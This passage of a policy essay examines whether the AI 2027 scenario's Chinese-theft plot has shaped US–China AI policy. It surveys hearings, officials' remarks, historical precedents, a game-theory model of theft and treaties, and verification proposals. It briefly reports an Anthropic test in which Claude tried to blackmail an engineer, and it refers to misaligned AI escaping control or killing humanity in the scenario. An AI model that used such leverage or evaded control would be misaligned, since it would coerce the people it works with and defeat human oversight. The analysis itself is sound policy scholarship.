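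*AI 2027* has China nationalising AI research and sending most of its new chips to one secure site by mid-2026. In November 2026, Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, was looking for computing power in Europe and planning to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it could train on their processors. One of the sources said that capacity within China could not replace what Moonshot might lose abroad. A defender of *AI 2027* can fairly say that current policy proves little about later policy, and that the General Secretary in the story changes his mind too, but in the story he does so by mid-2026.

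Mahmood sees "steps toward nationalization" in China's subsidies for data centres, its plan to link them into a national network and reports that DeepSeek's researchers had to hand in their passports. But many governments subsidise industries they consider important, and a company with valuable secrets may want to keep its staff in the country. These steps would make a centralised project easier to start, but they fall well short of the project in the scenario. A defender of the scenario must now expect that project to come later than the scenario has it.

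### What would distinguish a race

How China allocates its chips would be the most informative thing to watch. A company trying to make money uses much of its computing power to serve customers. A government racing to superintelligence would take chips away from profitable products and give them to one project, as it does in "China Wakes Up". If Moonshot and its competitors suddenly lost domestic computing capacity while China's total supply kept growing, the chips would have to be going to someone else, and foreign analysts would have good reason for alarm. But nobody has a reliable estimate of China's total, and satellite pictures of data centres don't show which chips are inside.

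How companies use their own best models would also help distinguish the two explanations. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training, according to CNAS. That alone doesn't settle the question, since any company would like cheaper research. A developer would be behaving like OpenBrain if it kept its strongest model off the market for many months and used most of its computing power to have that model build the next one.

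An end to open release would be harder to interpret. Beijing might restrict a model because criminals could use it to attack Chinese banks, much as the United States has limited access to Mythos. Companies might also close their models to charge for them. A better test would be whether a Chinese company published its weights after taking a clear lead in some important ability. That would give up an advantage, so it would be strong evidence against a race, whereas publishing while behind, as companies do now, is only weak evidence.

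Researchers' movements could provide earlier warning. China's leading AI scientists are a small, closely connected group, and many have experience abroad. If people from rival companies stopped publishing at about the same time and moved to the same place, it would be hard to find a commercial explanation. Travel restrictions at a single company are much weaker evidence.

How Chinese spies and developers use the AI abilities they obtain is a better guide to their aims than which abilities they target. The distillation campaigns targeted coding and the use of software tools. Customers pay for these skills, but an AI also needs them to automate AI research, so the choice of targets fits both a business and a race. So far, distilled abilities have appeared within months in cheap models that anyone can use. If China stole a leading model's weights and no new product followed, that would look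 much more like the scenario.

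## Whether these stories have moved policy

Officials in Washington could act on a story about Chinese theft whether or not China is racing, but a hawkish decision that follows a scenario may have other causes. To show influence, a critic has to find an official who read the scenario, or heard its argument secondhand, and then did something they would not have done otherwise. At least one very senior official read *AI 2027*, but it is much harder to show that reading it changed his decisions.

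### What Vance told Douthat

On May 15, 2025, the *New York Times* published a podcast conversation between its columnist Ross Douthat and Daniel Kokotajlo. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked whether humans would merge with a machine god or their own creation would destroy them. A few days later he interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome, where both men were attending Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass (Catholic News Agency, 2025). They met in the American embassy to the Vatican, and much of the conversation was about Catholicism, immigration and the courts (Douthat, *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*).

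When the conversation turned to AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he had not listened to the podcast. He didn't name *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo was the guest, and Axios later reported as fact that Vance had read it. If he had, it reached him within about six weeks of its publication.

Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said twice that he didn't know. He added that part of the arms race was whether China would also pause. If it didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

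Gyges takes this answer as proof that the warning failed. The scenario was supposed to make officials take a pause seriously, but Gyges thinks it left this official believing that a pause could hurt America.

A defender of the scenario thought this was uncharitable. The defender wrote that American officials had approached every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it was an achievement that the vice president didn't dismiss a pause at once. Gyges replied that officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always reject the pause.

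Both of them draw large conclusions from a few sentences. Douthat raised the arms race in his question, so Vance's reply doesn't show what he would have said unprompted. Vance had also expressed much of this outlook before the scenario was published. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that he also said some authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States did not sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and safe AI, and that China surprised observers by signing it.

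*AI 2027* was published seven weeks after that speech, so it can't have given Vance the idea that hostile governments steal AI, or that caution could cost America its lead. The scenario may have strengthened these beliefs, or it may have made him more willing to discuss a pause. The interview is consistent with either effect, and also with no effect.

Vance doubted whether China would stop too, and inspections might ease that doubt. His answer is therefore less hostile to a pause than Gyges suggests, though it committed him to nothing. Neither Gyges nor the defender cites a decision that Vance made differently after reading the scenario.

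### Theft and superintelligence in Congress

Five weeks after *AI 2027* came out, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing, *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), on trade secrets and the "global AI arms race". The hearing's title resembles the scenario's plot. But testimony to the same subcommittee, published by CSET, took its forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It argued that the government had to protect these companies' secrets and also monitor what they were building, which makes the danger of theft a reason for Washington to watch American developers more closely.

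The most revealing hearing took place in June 2025, before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chairman, John Moolenaar, opens by declaring "a new Cold War". He accused China of smuggling chips and stealing intellectual property, and gave DeepSeek's distillation of American models as an example. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI".

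At the hearing, Krishnamoorthi explained what losing control of AI might mean by showing a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. Neither he nor Moolenaar mentioned *AI 2027* in his opening statement. People at the hearing drew more varied conclusions than its subtitle, "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", suggests.

| Speaker | What worried them | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
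| John Moolenaar, Republican chairman | Theft and chip smuggling | Location checks on advanced chips |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, senior Democrat | Chinese control of AGI, and AI that escapes control | A safety law for AGI; no Chinese models in federal agencies |
| Thomas Mahnken, defence analyst | Americans slowing down out of fear, or letting China take their innovations | Tighter protection of data and faster adoption of AI |
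| Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon's AI centre | Losing to China, and losing control of superintelligence | Better security, faster adoption, classified safety tests and narrow talks with China |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | Winning without making AI safe | An American lead and serious work on safety |
| Seth Moulton, Democrat | Adversaries' most extreme uses of AI | An agreement resembling the Geneva Conventions |

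Krishnamoorthi wanted his proposed AGI Safety Act to keep both American and Chinese systems off the market until they were safe. Beall said the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage, and the other, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time". He promised to outcompete Beijing but, in the same statement, recommended talking to it if uncontrollable AI seemed near. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement".

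Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked at a congressional hearing whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of an advanced system. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, still saw far too much obsession with beating China, but considered the hearing progress.

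If scenarios like *AI 2027* contributed to this change of mood, they seem to have made members more afraid of China and also of losing control of AI. But members had other sources. Neal Dunn, a Republican, cited an Anthropic test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. That test is a simpler explanation for his concern than a fictional scenario.

Law professor Gilad Abiri cites *AI 2027*'s leaked weights in a footnote to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the scenario to illustrate how leaked weights can wipe out a safer developer's advantages and how racing leaves governments less time to agree on arms control. His article argues for stronger regulation, which is the opposite of the conclusion critics fear. Gyges and the other critics have not named a bill or hearing that relied on the theft scene.

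By 2026 Congress could discuss stolen AI without relying on a scenario. In April, about two months after Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models, the same House committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The witnesses listed in *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* included Mahmood, who urged "decisive congressional action" against China's illicit acquisition of American AI. Despite the hearing's hawkish title, they also included a sceptic, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Chinese developers are mostly pursuing efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

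Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked experts at another gathering of lawmakers whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Min. His question is close to the moral of the race ending, but nothing in the account suggests that he got it from there.

### The race before *AI 2027*

Transformer's account of how technology companies sold the idea of a race begins in 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators in 2018 after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, said that restricting innovations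 such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

Defence companies made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase coincided with the lobbying, though the Pentagon had its own reasons to want more AI.

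The connection between argument and policy is easier to follow for chips. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a government advisory body, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Wired* traced the main work on these controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission.

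The evidence for that influence is a recommendation, a person who carried it into government and a policy that resembled it. *AI 2027* has no comparable evidence of influence, and it appeared two and a half years after the controls.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the idea spread among American officials that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. These are also the main assumptions of *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. When a scenario and a policy share an assumption, it may have reached both from the same circle of researchers, companies and foundations. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for instance, correctly predicted export controls on chips, but these were already being debated, and the commission had recommended tighter controls that same year.

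Aschenbrenner's essay is more likely than *AI 2027* to have influenced policy, because it came earlier and openly recommended one. Transformer's article lists it among the works that developed the race narrative, but Biden's advisers had put the first chip controls in place twenty months before it came out. The article gives more evidence that Aschenbrenner himself benefited. Soon after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

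Transformer's history shows more clearly that companies profited from the race story than which decisions the story changed. It also acknowledges that some people who tell the story believe it. Transformer discloses that its main funder paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the organisations whose influence it describes.

Officials have also used the race argument to defend opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping chips from China. In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* came out, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. For Sacks, winning meant the world would run on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

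The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 concentrated on removing rules, building data centres faster and spreading American technology abroad. These policies are hawkish in that they aim for American dominance, but they don't follow from a story in which China steals the best model. An administration guided by that story would be expected to worry about AGI, protect AI companies' model weights and restrict chips further, as the President does in the story. Moolenaar's proposal to track chips does fit that pattern.

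### Beating China as a reason not to regulate

Companies and politicians have also cited the race with China to oppose rules for American developers. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its March 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times, including in its arguments for using copyrighted material to train AI.

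*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects later examples from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. Industry groups cited the race to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025.

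When Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI more widely, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the scenario, OpenBrain's executives reason in much the same way when they keep Agent-4 running. Hegseth's remark suggests that the scenario's warning had not persuaded the Pentagon, but it doesn't show that the scenario encouraged him, since he may never have read it.

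Abiri sets aside whether a race exists and argues that deregulation would help America win one only if three things were true: a lead gained through speed would last, rules slow companies down considerably, and getting ahead without safeguards would make the country safer on balance. He disputes all three. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

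Arbel and Tokson add that a leader's success can help its rivals. When OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, it kept its methods secret. But others learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published a reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in some industries, such as advanced chipmaking equipment, have lasted for decades. An AI that improved itself might also produce a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to hinder this.

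Stories about China stealing AI models are awkward for people who want fewer rules, because a lead is worth less if China can steal it, and the obvious remedy is to make companies secure their weights. Arbel and Tokson also note that racing makes AI companies less secure. These problems may be why the anti-regulation slogans that Transformer collected are about China taking the lead or surging ahead, and never about stolen weights.

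The race argument has had mixed success in Congress, where the moratorium never became law. Several Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, reportedly asked their leader to drop it, and Arkansas's Republican governor wrote against it. Many politicians who wanted to beat China evidently did not think this required states to give up their powers.

There is some evidence that race framing has discouraged cooperation. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international regulation with two Chinese scientists in Washington in 2026, conservatives attacked him for it.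 These are anecdotes, but they concern the effect Rendall and colleagues predict. The cause in Shanghai was a US government document, and Chinese readers had far more reason to see American intentions in it than in a story on a website.

Despite the attacks, Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That month Cruz, who had wanted to outrace China rather than regulate AI, was preparing an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. The researcher had said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the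 end of the decade.

Warnings from inside a leading company, backed by real incidents, appear to have influenced some members of Congress more visibly than any scenario has. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI gave *AI 2027* a little of the same authority, so it is hard to separate the effect of the story from the effect of who told it.

### What an experiment could settle

The simplest test of how theft plots affect readers would be to show some people a scenario with the theft and others a version without it, but no published experiment appears to have done this. The study Falcucci cites, on hostile descriptions of an adversary, is relevant but did not test an AI scenario.

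A 2018 American survey came closer. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults about an AI arms race between the United States and China. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message, a warning about the risk of war, an appeal to common humanity or no extra message, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about such a race has to explain the trade-off between these policies. Participants read short messages rather than a long story, four years before ChatGPT, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of *AI 2027*.

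A better test would use four versions of one scenario. Two would include a Chinese theft, and two would attribute the pressure on OpenBrain to American competitors. Within each pair, one version would end with misaligned AI killing almost everyone, and the other would stop before the ending. If the theft reduced support for a pause even among people who had read about the extinction, Gyges would have good evidence that the thriller outweighs the warning. If the extinction raised support for a pause equally with and without the theft, the authors could say that readers had understood them.

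Such an experiment would have to be large. If half of readers supported a pause after one version and 55 percent did after another, researchers would need about 1,560 people per version, or roughly 6,250 for all four, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A five-point change in public opinion could matter to a politician, but a survey of a few hundred people would probably miss it.

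Policymakers are harder to study by experiment because there are so few of them. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part and each read one of two versions, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about twelve percentage points or more. It would provide almost no evidence about a single reader such as Vance. Evidence about officials will have to come mainly from documents, memoirs and interviews, which historians have used to study the influence of earlier stories.

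### *The Day After* and Reagan

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the effects of nuclear war on people in Kansas and Missouri. The film never makes clear which side fired first. People often credit it with strengthening support for arms control, especially with changing President Ronald Reagan's mind.

Reagan saw the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Like Vance, he responded to a warning about catastrophe partly by thinking about an adversary. The same resolve could lead a viewer to support a treaty or more missiles.

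Reagan's policy did soften soon afterwards. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. In *The Reagan Reversal*, the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that the change began before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and counts the film among its causes. But in the autumn of 1983 Reagan had also been briefed on American plans for nuclear war and had learned that a NATO exercise might have alarmed Soviet leaders. Some historians stress that he had hated nuclear weapons for years, or that no treaty was possible until Gorbachev wanted one.

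Surveys around the time of the broadcast found little change in Americans' views on arms policy, despite the film's large audience. Many people had, however, been thinking and talking about nuclear war. The film was probably one influence among others on a president who was already inclined to agree with it. If *AI 2027* affected Vance, it was probably also one influence among others, but his existing beliefs pointed him towards competition.

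### Spy fiction before 1914

British invasion stories are closer in content to a scenario about Chinese theft. In *The Invasion of 1910*, which the *Daily Mail* serialised in 1906, William Le Queux described a German army marching through England. He wanted readers to support compulsory military service. The prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, complained in Parliament that the story would inflame opinion abroad and alarm the more ignorant public at home. Critics of race framing make much the same complaint today.

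Le Queux followed it in 1909 with *Spies of the Kaiser*, which imagined thousands of German agents in Britain. Readers wrote to him about suspicious foreigners, and he passed letters on to James Edmonds, the army officer in charge of looking for spies. Edmonds presented such cases to a government committee, which concluded that Germany had an extensive espionage network in Britain. That year the government created the Secret Service Bureau, from which MI5 and MI6 descend. In 1911 Parliament rushed through a much stricter Official Secrets Act.

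Historians such as Christopher Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorised history, accept that spy fiction contributed to these decisions, but they also find that the network was mostly imaginary. German naval intelligence had a few agents in Britain, many of them not very good, but no secret army was waiting for an invasion. The institution that the fiction helped to create did catch some real spies.

The invasion novels did not achieve everything their writers wanted. Britain introduced conscription only in 1916, more than a year into the war. Le Queux and his readers made the British more suspicious of Germans, but historians usually name alliances, the naval competition and the crisis in the Balkans as the main causes of the war, not the novels.

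Coincidence can easily be mistaken for influence, as it was with another novel from these years, Erskine Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903). In it, two Englishmen discover German preparations for an invasion across the North Sea. Childers noted in a postscript that the government had chosen a site for a naval base, on the Firth of Forth, while the book was in the press. Admirers have nonetheless credited the novel with persuading the government to build a base on Britain's North Sea coast.

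Historians can trace the spy scare from Le Queux's readers to Edmonds and then to the committee. Nobody has yet traced a decision in Washington to the theft in *AI 2027*. But the British government took decades to open most of its files on the spy scare, and the American files on AI are only a few years old.

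## Whether a story about theft leaves room for agreement

In *AI 2027*, American diplomats sketch an arms control treaty only after China has stolen Agent-2, and officials set the idea aside to try to extend the US lead. Critics complain that a plot like this leads readers to overlook cooperation. But the theft is also a reason to doubt that a lead is worth having, since a reader could conclude that OpenBrain spent a fortune on a model that strengthened its rival.

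### One theft, two conclusions

A hawk can argue that a government willing to steal a model would also cheat on a treaty. Any deal on AI would depend on honest declarations about chips and training runs, and the theft suggests that this government's declarations can't be trusted. On this view, proposing limits to it looks naive, and the sensible response is to secure the next model and build it faster.

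Someone who favours restraint can also use the theft to make their case. If China can copy each American model soon after OpenBrain finishes it, racing gives the United States only a few weeks' advantage and leaves both countries with more dangerous AI.

The earlier payoff example, with numbers that are again only illustrative, can show when this second argument works. In the prisoner's dilemma version, racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4, so a government races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. If a thief copies the leader's model, both countries are in the race and the leader gets only 2. With a probability of theft *t*, racing alone is therefore worth 5(1 − *t*) + 2*t* on average, or 5 − 3*t*, which is less than 4 when *t* exceeds 1/3. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, because neither government builds a model that could be stolen.

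Past that point the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and a government will hold back if its trust in its rival, *p*, is at least 2/(1 + 3*t*).

| Chance of theft (*t*) | Average value of racing alone | Trust needed to hold back (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No level is enough |
| 1/3 | 4 | Complete certainty |
| 1/2 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The hawk's argument is about *p*, a government's confidence in its rival, and the other argument is about *t*, the chance of theft. A real theft would change both. Suppose a government is 90 percent confident in its rival and puts the chance of theft at 20 percent. It races, because no level of trust is enough when theft is that unlikely. Then it discovers a theft and raises its estimate of *t* to 50 percent. If its confidence in its rival stayed at 90 percent, it would now hold back. If the theft cut that confidence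 to 60 percent, it would keep racing.

In the second case, if inspectors catch half of all cheating in time, the trust needed falls from 0.80 to about 0.44, and the robbed government can hold back without trusting the thief any more than before. The same discovery can therefore support a treaty or prevent one, depending on whether anyone offers inspections along with it.

The example leaves out a good deal, including the victim's ability to improve its security after a theft. If better security brings *t* back below 1/3, racing becomes attractive again. American leaders in *AI 2027* have some reason to think their next lead will last, because OpenBrain's security improves after the theft. Repeated thefts would have strengthened the case for a treaty.

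Theft also has to reduce the leader's payoff enough to make racing worse than mutual restraint. DeepCent has too few chips to get full value from the stolen model. If a robbed leader still gets a payoff of 3.5 instead of 2, theft makes racing the worse option only when *t* exceeds 2/3.

The two countries also view the prospect of theft differently. A government that expects to steal successfully has less reason to sign an agreement, since it can let its rival pay for the research. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership becomes interested in arms control once theft has failed to close the gap with the United States.

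The argument can fail if the theft goes undetected, because nobody's estimate changes and the victim keeps racing for a lead it has already lost. A government that discovers the theft may retaliate, as the President does by sabotaging DeepCent. Retaliation makes the race worse for both sides, which should favour restraint, but it also makes both leaders less willing to be seen negotiating. The thief may also use the stolen model to attack its former owner.

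The value of 5 for winning alone is also open to dispute. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons, so even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, winning alone may be worth less than 4, which would make restraint the better choice even without theft. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A president who thinks AGI would disarm China will put a high value on winning, even if Fearon is right.

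### Guarding the weights under a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most restrictive of the proposed agreements. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, whereas Plan A would let AI advance under a shared ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Harms.

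The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller runs freely. These limits are severe, since DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the maximum number of operations, and by Luong's figures Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 15 times and xAI's Grok 4 about 500 times. People could keep using existing AI, but companies could not train new models on that scale.

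To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how they are used. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

Theft matters to this design because a limit on training assumes that anyone who wants a powerful model has to train it. A country could respect the limit of 10²⁴ operations and still obtain a model that took hundreds of times as much computation by stealing a copy. It could then run the copy on far fewer chips than the original training needed, which would make them harder for inspectors to find. Guarding the weights of existing models would therefore help inspectors keep countries from getting around the limit.

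A pause agreed between the United States and China would also be vulnerable to developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A third country that stole a leading model at the start of the pause could skip much of that time. Each government would then want the other's companies to have good security.

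The characters in *AI 2027* think about security very differently. But a measure that protects a treaty can look much like one that protects a secret project. According to the editors of the RAND and Perry World House collection, Mueller describes three strategies for averting an attack on an AGI project. A government can harden and conceal its facilities so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology.

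Hiding a data centre makes it harder to rob or sabotage, but it also gives the rival more to fear, which makes reassurance harder. Threats of retaliation are also limited, because a state must know who attacked it before it can retaliate, and cyberattacks and sabotage may stay covert. Theft is at least as hard to attribute.

Sarah Kreps, also in the collection, thinks most of the danger comes from a long period in which governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and she suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. If Kreps is right, the secrecy that follows a theft could be more dangerous than the theft, since a spy who reports accurately at least reduces the guessing. Miles Brundage disagrees about speed because he thinks competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security.

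Verification raises the same difficulty, because inspectors see much of what spies want to see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the collection why this problem is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes have visible facilities with a narrow purpose, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. Senators who have just read about an insider helping China steal from OpenBrain are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

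Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable, perhaps with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, so inspectors would need to see less. Companies would join to win government business and keep access to markets. But the cartel would do little to stop a company from building superintelligence for civilian use, which is what Scher and colleagues most want to prevent.

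Their coalition would also use export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, economic sanctions and visa bans to discourage others from building superintelligence. Beijing objects to several of these tools when Washington uses them alone. On December 1, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called American limits on overseas computing an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. It also complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets "without any factual basis", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Unlike a lock on a company's own weights, these measures single out particular countries. China might accept the same controls under a joint agreement, because it would have a say in where they applied.

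### What the two governments have done

Suspicion also marked the real talks from early on. American and Chinese officials held their first high-level discussion of AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

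The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks with China on AI until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. As late as May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that by September the two sides had held their first AI dialogue, during trade negotiations in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

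At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on September 25, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese version has "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American wording does not necessarily mean that the dialogue is about superintelligence. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

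Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that Bessent said future discussions could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a November speech, he added keeping "human judgment firmly in command" and methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that, according to China's account of the summit, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. All these dangers threaten both countries, and discussing them doesn't commit either country to building less AI.

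In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that before the channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to share. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

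Triolo also thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful warning has to describe what a model did, which reveals some of the model's abilities to the other government. A government that fears theft could therefore make its warnings too vague to help.

November brought new friction. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits on chips, and told reporters he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Three days later he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that they did so despite the new restrictions and a scandal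 over an alleged Chinese spy that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. (He later got his job back.)

Bessent then told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has said how anyone would monitor the agreement, and that Bessent argued at the same time that American laboratories must keep their lead. The two sides scheduled the next AI dialogue for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On December 4, ten days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, China's foreign ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain".

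The two governments kept arranging talks through a year of American accusations and sanctions over theft, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' charge. But the talks have been shallow, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He blames the competition itself, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and he would presumably say the same if nobody had written a scenario.

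Washington has behaved somewhat like the officials in *AI 2027*, who tighten export controls and try to stay ahead. It has also tried to hold talks, so it has followed, in part, the advice of people who think a lead must come first. The scenario was too gloomy if it implied that diplomats would get no hearing at all. But its Chinese leaders wanted a treaty to limit AI, and the 2026 announcements contain nothing of that kind. Plan A and the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose both need the two countries to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

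Perhaps the most encouraging fact for either plan is that a dangerous model restarted the talks. Within weeks, it changed the minds of officials who had shown little interest in discussing AI with China, and neither side had to trust the other more. Gilad Abiri, the law professor who used *AI 2027*'s leaked weights to argue for regulation, suggests in his column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each could impose such rules on its own companies without first agreeing to inspections.

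### Other ways to write the theft

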